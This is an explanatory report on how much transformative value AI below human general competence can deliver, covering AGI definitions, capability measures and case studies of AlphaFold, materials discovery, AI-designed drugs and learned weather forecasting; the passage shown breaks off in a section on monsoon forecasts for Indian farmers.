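# How much transformative value can come from AI that stays below human general competence?

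## What is being claimed, and what would count as transformative value?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that learn how to do a task from data or experience, whereas an ordinary program follows written instructions. Some do one kind of work, such as playing chess or, in the case of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicting the shapes of proteins. Others, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Several of the companies that build them are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

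Many people expect the great benefits of AI, such as much faster economic growth or cures for major diseases, to arrive only with systems that match or exceed humans across the board. The strong form of this view is that AI below that level will yield little transformative value, meaning a gain in output, health or knowledge comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The weak form is that such AI may yield a good deal, but most of the value still needs superhuman generality.

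One clear counterexample would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to settle because it concerns shares of the possible gain. Suppose lesser AI could double a country's output and superhuman general AI could quadruple it. The strong form would then be false, but the weak form would be true because lesser AI would supply only a third of the possible gain. Testing the weak form requires an estimate of what superhuman general AI would add, and nobody has yet observed such a system in an economy.

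In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd explains the reasoning behind the expectation. AI with a narrower range than humans remains a tool that makes people more productive. Electricity, computers and the internet were tools too, and growth stayed at about 2% a year. An AI that can do almost everything a person can do would be more like adding workers, and it could speed growth up. The doubtful step is the inference that a tool will bring only ordinary growth, and Todd allows that AI that excelled at scientific research might be transformative even if it could not do most other jobs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, goes further and argues that AI tools can give people the benefits they want without AGI.

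### Narrow systems and uneven general models

Human general competence here means the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks people do, including new and long ones, at the level of a capable adult. This definition deliberately leaves out economic value. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and using that definition would make the claim largely true by definition.

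An AI can fall below human general competence for different reasons. A narrow system is built for one kind of task. It may be superhuman at that task, but it needs retraining before it can do another. An uneven general model works in many domains, beats experts in some and falls short of ordinary competence in others. Todd, writing before OpenAI's GPT-6 came out, noted that the leading models could win gold at the mathematics Olympiad but did worse than almost anyone at a job such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

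Evidence about one of these types does not carry over to the other. The value of narrow systems depends on how many important problems people can turn into well-defined tasks with a score. Aguirre thinks there are many such problems, and that developers could probably train a narrow system to beat humans at nearly any discrete, well-defined task. An uneven general model already has breadth but lacks reliability. Aguirre gives the example of a 20-step task in which every step must be right. A model that is 97% reliable at each step would complete the task correctly only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54).

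### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre describes AI systems along three axes: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how independently a system acts. A passive system provides information for its user to act on, while an agent takes actions itself, with more or less supervision. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do and its ability to adapt to new ones. Intelligence is its competence at the tasks it does. Four familiar kinds of system differ considerably along these axes.

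| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor, such as AlphaFold | Low: a scientist supplies a sequence and gets a structure | Low | Superhuman at its one task |
| Driverless car | High: it steers and brakes without asking | Low | High, in driving only |
| Passive chatbot | Low: it answers and the user acts | High | Expert in some subjects, weak in others |
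| Agent built on a general model | High | High | As uneven as the underlying model |

The driverless car is a useful case because it has autonomy without generality, and people often confuse the two. The chatbot and the agent may contain the same model, because developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model many times and gives it tools. How much autonomy a general model has therefore depends partly on how developers deploy it.

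*Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human in which Aguirre makes the case for tools, gives examples of systems that are strong in a single property: an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Aguirre reserves the term "full" AGI for systems that combine all three properties and perform at or above the level of top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, a standard no single person meets. A wide range of systems would therefore pass the capable-adult line but fall short of Aguirre's, and someone who says that AI must "match humans" to be transformative could mean either standard.

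### How a capability profile is measured

A capability profile describes what a system can and cannot do, ability by ability. The most developed method for making one comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human test results and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, divides each into narrower ones, and tests AI systems on tasks adapted from human tests. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

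| Ability | What the tasks probe | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, inferring rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information | 2 | 4 |
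| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Seeing, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's zero for memory storage matters most. A typical task asks the system to recall a grocery list or a conversation from an earlier day. Developers compensate by feeding the model very long texts at each use, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". This is expensive, and they argue that it fails for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

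They also warn against relying on the total. A system could score 90 points with nothing for memory storage, and the total would hide a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same abilities with an adjustable exponent, on the ground that an extreme deficit in one ability usually impairs the whole person. GPT-5 scores 57% on a plain average but zero on a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, because one of the ten is zero. The geometric mean is probably the more accurate measure for a model that has to work alone over several weeks. A model that works beside a person who remembers last week's meeting is less impaired, because the person makes up for its missing memory, and this is the more common situation for questions of economic value.

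The measure excludes autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, so it covers only generality and intelligence among Aguirre's axes. It also tests breadth across ten known domains without testing whether a system can cope with conditions unlike any it has met. The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed GPT-5's 57% as its latest figure.

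### Where to set the bar for value

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on the effects of advanced AI, defined transformative AI as AI capable of causing socioeconomic change on a scale similar to the industrial revolution. Todd, who reports the definition, likes it because it specifies the effect but not the kind of system that causes it. It is therefore a fair standard here, since it doesn't assume that transformative AI must match human general competence. Todd objects that it doesn't help identify which systems would qualify. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for the size of the change.

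Growth rates can provide a measure of transformative value. An economy that grows at 2% a year goes from 100 to 149 in 20 years. At 3% it reaches 181, about 22% more than at 2%. At 5.5% it reaches 292, roughly twice as much as at 2%.

A doubling within 20 years is a reasonable bar for "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense. The one-point gain is a large benefit but falls short of that bar, though the time horizon matters, because an extra point sustained for 70 years also doubles output. The gain should also be measured against what would have happened without AI. Growth might otherwise have slowed, so AI could be worth a great deal even if the measured rate stayed at 2%.

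Company earnings are a poor substitute for either bar. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That is 0.1% of annual world output, which Aguirre puts at about $100 trillion, while one extra percentage point of growth in a single year would add $1 trillion. Profit leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, though. Hendrycks and colleagues keep revenue out of their definition of AGI because a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

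Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces, leaves out much of what people hope for from AI. Ten more healthy years for a retired person add little to it, and a cheap cure that replaces years of hospital treatment can lower it. A freely available protein structure or mathematical proof has no price, and affects GDP only if someone later uses it to make something.

For health, a comparable standard would be several more years of healthy life for most of a population, or the end of one of the leading causes of death. For knowledge, Todd imagines 100 years of scientific progress in 10, which is more than the standard requires. Doubling the pace of discovery across many sciences for 20 years would be closer to the economic standard. These are debatable judgements, but under them a medicine has to reach patients to count, and predictions, papers and benchmark scores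 are not benefits in themselves.

### Are the best models of late 2026 still below the line?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an agent that works directly inside other software. When asked at the briefing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said, "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). In remarks reprinted by Siegler (2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

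Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, posted that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester criticized both men in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It thought Huang's remark sounded like marketing, and that several of the ten tasks Marcus now asks for seemed closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

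The best independent evidence comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, all solvable by humans, in which a player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With that reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. GPT-5 had earned no points for adaptation, the ability to infer unstated rules from feedback, so the profile of AI abilities has clearly changed. The 37-point gap between the two settings also shows how much a model's apparent competence can depend on the memory that ordinary software provides. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill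 a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra qualifies. The games also differ from most work in having fixed rules and definite goals.

OpenAI's own results remain uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. These scores don't directly show how AI compares with people, since a capable adult with no training in programming would also do badly on Terminal-Bench. The society adds that there is no generally accepted test of AGI and that neither Brockman nor Huang named a test.

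By the capable-adult standard, Astra is probably still an uneven general model, though much nearer the threshold than GPT-5 was. The remaining doubt is about lasting memory and long, open-ended work. Todd saw the clearest failures of earlier models in these areas, and a puzzle game provides little evidence about them. A full ten-ability score for Astra would narrow the disagreement. Until somebody publishes one, Brockman can count whatever the newest models achieve as an early benefit of AGI, and a sceptic can count the same achievements as proof of how much value AI can produce without general competence. AlphaFold does not raise this problem, because nobody considers a protein predictor to be AGI.

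## What have superhuman narrow systems done for science and medicine?

AlphaFold is the best-documented case of a narrow system changing a science. Researchers have had free access to it since 2021, long enough for economists to look for its effects.

### The problem AlphaFold solves

Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but they need an experiment to find the shape. Most often they use X-ray crystallography, in which they crystallize the protein, fire X-rays at it and infer the shape from the pattern the rays make.

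*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026), estimates that these experiments take months to years and cost $100,000 or more per protein. In about 50 years, researchers found the shapes of roughly 130,000 distinct proteins, less than 0.1% of those whose sequences they knew.

A computer can't feasibly find a protein's shape by trying every possible one. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. A search that tried 10^13 a second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

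### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), predicts protein structures using mostly evolutionary evidence.

1. It searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines them up in a table with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. Some positions tend to change together over the course of evolution. They often touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact can spoil the fit until a matching change on the other side restores it.
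2. It builds another table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, which holds its current estimate of how the two lie in relation to each other. A neural network passes information back and forth between the two tables through 48 successive blocks. It updates the pairs in groups of three because distances have to form possible triangles: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
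3. It turns these estimates into a shape. Every amino acid starts as a separate body at the same point in space, and the network moves and rotates them in repeated steps. The chain may break along the way, which lets the network correct one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. The result then goes back through the whole network for further rounds of correction.
4. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well that part of the prediction will match an experiment.

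AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists have deposited their results since the 1970s. AlphaFold's developers then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new copy from scratch on both sets. The system therefore depended on five decades of expensive experiments, carefully archived and free to use, and few other fields have a comparable resource.

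A contest called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested such methods every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. Up to 2016, the winners' average scores rarely passed 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. The assessors had long considered a prediction scoring 90 to be as accurate as an experiment. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on more than 3,000 newer structures without close relatives in its training data and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms, so its accuracy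 largely held up outside the contest.

### What AlphaFold leaves out

CASP's founder, John Moult, said after the 2020 contest that the protein-folding problem was solved "in some sense". The qualification is important because AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default state, but proteins change shape when they meet a drug, another protein or a different level of salt. Drug designers often want to know the shape a protein takes in one of those situations. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with drug-like molecules and DNA, but it too predicts static structures rather than how the molecules move.

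The confidence scores can also mislead. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, which found that about 10% of the amino acids placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully wrong positions. Biologists also can't tell from a protein's shape alone what it does in the body or whether it has any part in a disease.

### What researchers did with the predictions

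In July 2021 Google DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put 365,000 predicted protein structures in a free database. A year later the database held more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein biologists had catalogued. The main exception was viral proteins, which Google DeepMind left out for safety reasons.

Researchers took up AlphaFold 2 very quickly. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found nearly 41,000 papers that directly cite the core AlphaFold 2 papers, about two-thirds of them because they build on its methods. A matched comparison of 659 articles, summarised by the European research programme ATTRACT, found that papers citing only the AlphaFold database were more often about applications such as drug discovery and disease, and less often about algorithms, than papers citing only the original article.

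Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also tried to estimate how AlphaFold 2 affected the researchers who built on it. They compared these researchers with others who had similar earlier records, some working in ordinary structural biology and some building on other recent advances in the field. AlphaFold 2 users deposited experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than the ordinary group. They published only 2.5% more papers, about the same gain as users of the other advances, and their work drew 8% more citations.

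Part of the apparent 45–49% productivity gain probably reflects who chose to use AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say their design can't establish strict causal links, because well-funded or ambitious laboratories may adopt new tools first. Hill and Stein counted all the experimental structures that researchers deposited and found almost no change in the rate after AlphaFold's release. If the tool had made its many users nearly half as productive again, the total should have risen noticeably. Hill and Stein also cite Yu (2026), who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study, acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for the work but describes it as an independent assessment.

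The total did not fall either, even though a computer can predict in minutes a structure that might take months to solve by experiment. Hill and Stein found that experimenters were using the predictions to speed up their own work. To turn X-ray data into a structure, crystallographers usually start from the known shape of a similar protein. If nobody has solved a similar protein, AlphaFold can supply the starting shape. By early 2024, among proteins without a close relative of known structure, more than half of the new structures built from a starting shape used one from AlphaFold.

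### A natural experiment on half a million proteins

Hill and Stein had a better way to isolate AlphaFold's causal effect on research beyond structural biology. About 8% of the proteins in a curated catalogue already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out, so AlphaFold added little information about them. For the other 92%, it supplied a structure where there had been none. Hill and Stein therefore used the solved proteins as a control group and tested whether research on the unsolved ones started to grow faster after July 2021. They tracked 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and excluded papers that only reported a structure.

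Research on solved and unsolved proteins had been growing at similar rates before the AlphaFold release. Afterwards, the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the solved ones, and the gap reached 35–40% by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that an unrelated event caused the shift.

One paper in the data, for example, describes how the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory used AlphaFold to study how zebrafish eggs recognise sperm. The team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold provided the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer, which they then confirmed in the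 laboratory.

This is good evidence that a narrow system caused new science, but the size of the effect is less certain. The estimate compares unsolved proteins with solved ones, so some of the gain may be work that would otherwise have gone to solved proteins. Unsolved proteins also made up 92% of the sample but only about half of the research, because each solved protein had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers on average. Even if none of the extra work was diverted from solved proteins, total protein research would have risen by roughly a tenth over the period, and by something like a fifth in 2024.

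That is a remarkable result for one piece of software, but it is well short of doubling the pace of discovery, and it concerns only one part of biology. A count of papers could also understate or overstate the effect, depending on how important the new papers are.

### Does AI widen science or narrow it?

Hill and Stein describe AlphaFold as a floodlight because it drew attention to neglected proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson likewise found that AlphaFold's users worked on more unusual structures. The largest study of AI across the sciences suggests that AI has the opposite effect.

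*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't. But with the adoption of AI, the range of topics that science covered shrank by 4.63%, and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. This is probably because AI tools work best where there is already a lot of data, so scientists who use them concentrate on the same data-rich problems.

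The threefold difference in papers is probably not all due to AI. Productive scientists with money and students may take up new methods sooner, as they seem to have done with AlphaFold. The narrowing of research questions is a small effect by comparison, but if AI helps each scientist publish more on a shrinking set of questions, gains in individual output will overstate the gain to knowledge.

The two findings are compatible. Before AlphaFold, biologists who wanted to work from a protein's structure had good reason to stay close to the proteins others had solved. AlphaFold removed that reason by predicting structures for almost all the rest at once. Most AI tools don't fill gaps like this, and they need plentiful data from the start. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that even AlphaFold may encourage scientists to concentrate on questions that suit AI.

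### Materials: more predictions than anyone could test

Finding new materials looks like a similar problem. The number of possible crystals is vast, experiments are slow, and a better battery or solar cell could be worth a great deal. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes new crystals by altering known ones and estimates whether each would be stable. A crystal is stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. GNoME produced 2.2 million candidates, of which the team listed about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

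*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. AI software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software analysed X-ray data from the products. The team reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted.

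Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data in *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic materials prediction and autonomous synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements randomly share the same positions. The predicted structures gave each element its own positions, and the software misidentified the disordered compounds as new. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

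Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial intelligence driving materials discovery?*, examined GNoME's list of compounds and found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known crystals, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

GNoME shouldn't be called a failure on this basis, because new materials often take decades to find a use and some on its list may be valuable. But two differences help explain why AlphaFold changed its field quickly and GNoME hasn't. CASP tested AlphaFold against experimental results it had never seen, while GNoME's predictions had mostly been checked by another calculation, which estimated a compound's energy but did not establish whether anyone could make it or would want it. A predicted protein structure also describes something that already exists in nature and that biologists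 may already be studying, so it can be useful immediately, whereas a predicted crystal has no use until somebody makes it and finds a use for it.

### The path from a protein to a medicine

People had the highest hopes for AlphaFold in medicine, where most of the value for ordinary people would also lie. Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change how it behaves. Developers first have to establish that a protein matters in a disease, which makes it a target. They then look for a molecule that binds to the target, improve that molecule, test it in animals for harmful effects, and run trials in people.

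A structure is most useful for finding and improving the molecule. For example, researchers already knew that the AIDS virus needs an enzyme called HIV protease to copy itself when they found the enzyme's structure in 1989. Chemists designed molecules to fit into its well-defined pocket, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of them in 1995. Regulators sped up the process because of the epidemic. It usually takes 10–15 years, according to Hill and Stein.

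Hill and Stein expected AlphaFold to increase early drug work on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved, but found no increase by 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and the data come mainly from published papers and patents, so they miss much of what companies do in private. Hill and Stein doubt the explanation is that experimenters had already solved all the proteins worth targeting, because as many as 4,500 human proteins may be suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure alone isn't enough to start drug work on a protein. HIV protease was a promising target because biologists knew what it did before they knew its structure. For most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold revealed, biologists are only now working out what the proteins do.

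Trials then remove most of the candidates. The following figures come from the FDA by way of AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Trial phase | Participants | Main question | Length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
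| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that only about 6–7% of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that researching and developing a drug costs up to $2.6 billion and takes up to 15 years.

### How AI-designed drugs are doing in trials

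No regulator had approved an AI-discovered drug by late November 2026, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous website. It lists 117 drug candidates that had some help from AI and had entered human trials by July 2025. AIAIAI.FYI also reports no full FDA approvals, and adds that companies have no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered".

The drug closest to approval shows why the label is difficult to apply. Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a skin disease, and the FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a trial against an approved drug of the same type, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for the other drug. Nimbus discovered it using physics simulations together with machine learning, and the protein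 it acts on was already a known target. FDA approval would therefore be evidence that computation can design a better molecule for a target that people have already found, which may help patients a lot.

Rentosertib is a better test of AI because software chose the target as well as the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes it harder to breathe. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, one program identified the protein TNIK as the target and another designed a molecule to block it. Respiratory Therapy reports that in a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

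These results are encouraging, but the trial was very small. The 71 patients were split among three dosing schedules and a placebo, so each group probably had fewer than 20, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. In July 2026 the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced the start of a phase 3 trial that will follow about 320 patients for a year and measure how quickly their lung function declines.

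Other candidates have failed. Bilodeau cites VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial. Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spinoff meant to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given a drug to anyone by November. On the whole, AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau cautions that the advantage may not last into later testing.

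### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Narrow tools could improve this process by speeding up discovery or by reducing the share of drugs that fail, and the two improvements differ greatly in value. Suppose a medicine takes 12 years to develop, 4 for discovery and 8 for testing, and 10% of the candidates that enter trials succeed.

| Change | Years to a medicine | Medicines per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
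| None | 12 | 10 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 10 | 10 |
| Discovery is instant | 8 | 10 |
| Clinical success doubles | 12 | 20 |

Instant discovery saves a third of the time. For somebody who is already ill, having a drug four years sooner could be the difference between life and death. But it is a single step forward in time. Once it has happened, the number of new medicines each year stays the same unless more candidates go into trials, and those extra trials need money, doctors and patients. Doubling the success rate produces twice as many medicines from the trials that companies already run. (The general rule for how slow steps limit a process belongs to the economics of automation.)

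Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up drug discovery. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that, according to scientists at several of the largest drug companies, AI has cut the time to produce new molecules and bring them into trials by as much as half. In the article's example, that would save 2 years out of 12. The companies are describing their own best results, and they don't separate narrow tools from general models. Two months earlier, Primack and Rychlewski were more sceptical of the industry's rhetoric in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026).

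Reducing failures would be harder. The advantage AI drugs have shown so far is in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Even if every drug passed phase 1, instead of 70%, and nothing else changed, the number of medicines would rise by about 43% rather than double. The larger losses come in phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug helps patients. A well-designed molecule will still fail if it acts on a protein that has little to do with the disease, and AlphaFold can't identify which proteins matter in a disease.

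A different narrow tool might help by choosing better targets, a task defined well enough for software to attempt. Rentosertib is the most advanced drug to come from such an attempt so far. Its developers have to wait years to learn whether a choice of target was right, whereas AlphaFold had more than 100,000 known protein structures to learn from. It is therefore reasonable to expect narrow tools to supply a good part of the gain in speed fairly soon, but the gain in success is much less certain.

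Even a good result for rentosertib would not settle whether AI improves a drug's chance of success, since a quarter or more of ordinary drugs that reach phase 3 also pass it. The 117 candidates already in trials by July 2025 will be more informative as a group. At the FDA's usual rates, 7 or 8 of them would pass all three phases. If AI has doubled the chance of success, the number should be closer to 15. Trials are slow, so the count may not be complete until the early 2030s.

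## What do narrow systems deliver in weather forecasting and driving?

Weather forecasts and taxi rides reach people the same day, so they are a better test of narrow AI's everyday value than medicines, which take years to reach patients however quickly software designs them. A weather model only produces a forecast, while a driverless car has to act on its own reading of the road within a second or so.

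### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model is a physics simulation. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each. It then uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how these will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until the forecast extends to next week. This requires a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading models of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

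A learned model forecasts the weather without the equations. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, describes how ECMWF trained its own model, AIFS. The network was trained to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, for the years 1979 to 2018. At one snapshot every six hours, that is about 58,000 examples. ECMWF then fine-tuned the network on the analyses it makes for its daily forecasts. To forecast ten days ahead, AIFS takes 40 six-hour steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. Google DeepMind had trained an earlier model, GraphCast, in a similar way.

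AIFS has been in daily operation since February 2025. According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, AIFS produces a ten-day global forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system. This speed and efficiency make it easier to run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If the forecasts diverge, the forecaster knows the outcome is uncertain.

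Weather forecasting with learned models still relies on physics models. ERA5 was built with one, and most AI models still need one to turn the latest observations into a starting point, though developers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations.

### How accurate the learned models are

Learned weather models now usually get better average scores than physics-based ones. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a lead of 12 to 24 hours over the physics-based IFS, so the AI forecast for six days ahead is about as good as the IFS forecast for five or five and a half. The lead is about a day for rainfall and for wind speed 100 metres above the ground, which matters to wind farms. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version that includes the sea surface reduced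 errors in forecast wave height by about 10%, also a gain of roughly a day.

AI forecasts don't have the advantage on every variable. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's two 50-member ensembles, one AI and one physics-based, on wind speed 10 metres above the ground and found the uncorrected physics forecasts substantially better at every range tested. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so that result applies to the previous versions.

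Rare extremes are a more serious concern, because a model trained on past weather might fail in conditions beyond anything in the record, which is when a warning is most valuable. A global study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that much of this apparent weakness came from comparing different kinds of forecast.

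Many AI models learn to minimise their average squared error, which leads them to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a 20% chance of being 40°C and an 80% chance of being 35°C. The best forecast by that standard is 36°C, so the model will appear to have missed the heatwave if the temperature reaches 40°C. A single run of a physics model produces one possible future and will sometimes show 40°C. An ensemble of either type of model should show 40°C in about a fifth of its members, so comparing ensembles is fairer.

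Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from the IFS ensemble and two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, GenCast's overall error was 17% lower than that of the IFS, and WeatherNext 2's was 25% lower. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

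These figures probably overstate the advantage somewhat. A simple statistical correction, of the kind many weather services already apply, cut the share of records the IFS missed to 9–16%, though the AI models still gave better probabilities for record heat. Wessel and colleagues also judged the forecasts against the same type of ECMWF analyses that had been used to tune the AI models. The results against ERA5 were mixed. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were still ahead on record heat by 7–19%, depending on the model and the time of day. The study gives good reason to doubt that AI is worse at forecasting record heat, but it covers only one year and one variable. It remains unclear whether AI is worse at forecasting tropical cyclones and extreme rain, which are rarer and harder to test.

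### What a monsoon forecast is worth

Many Indian farmers depend on rain and plant when the monsoon arrives. If they sow after an early shower and the rain then stops, they can lose the seed. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry, working with the University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, sent 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead.

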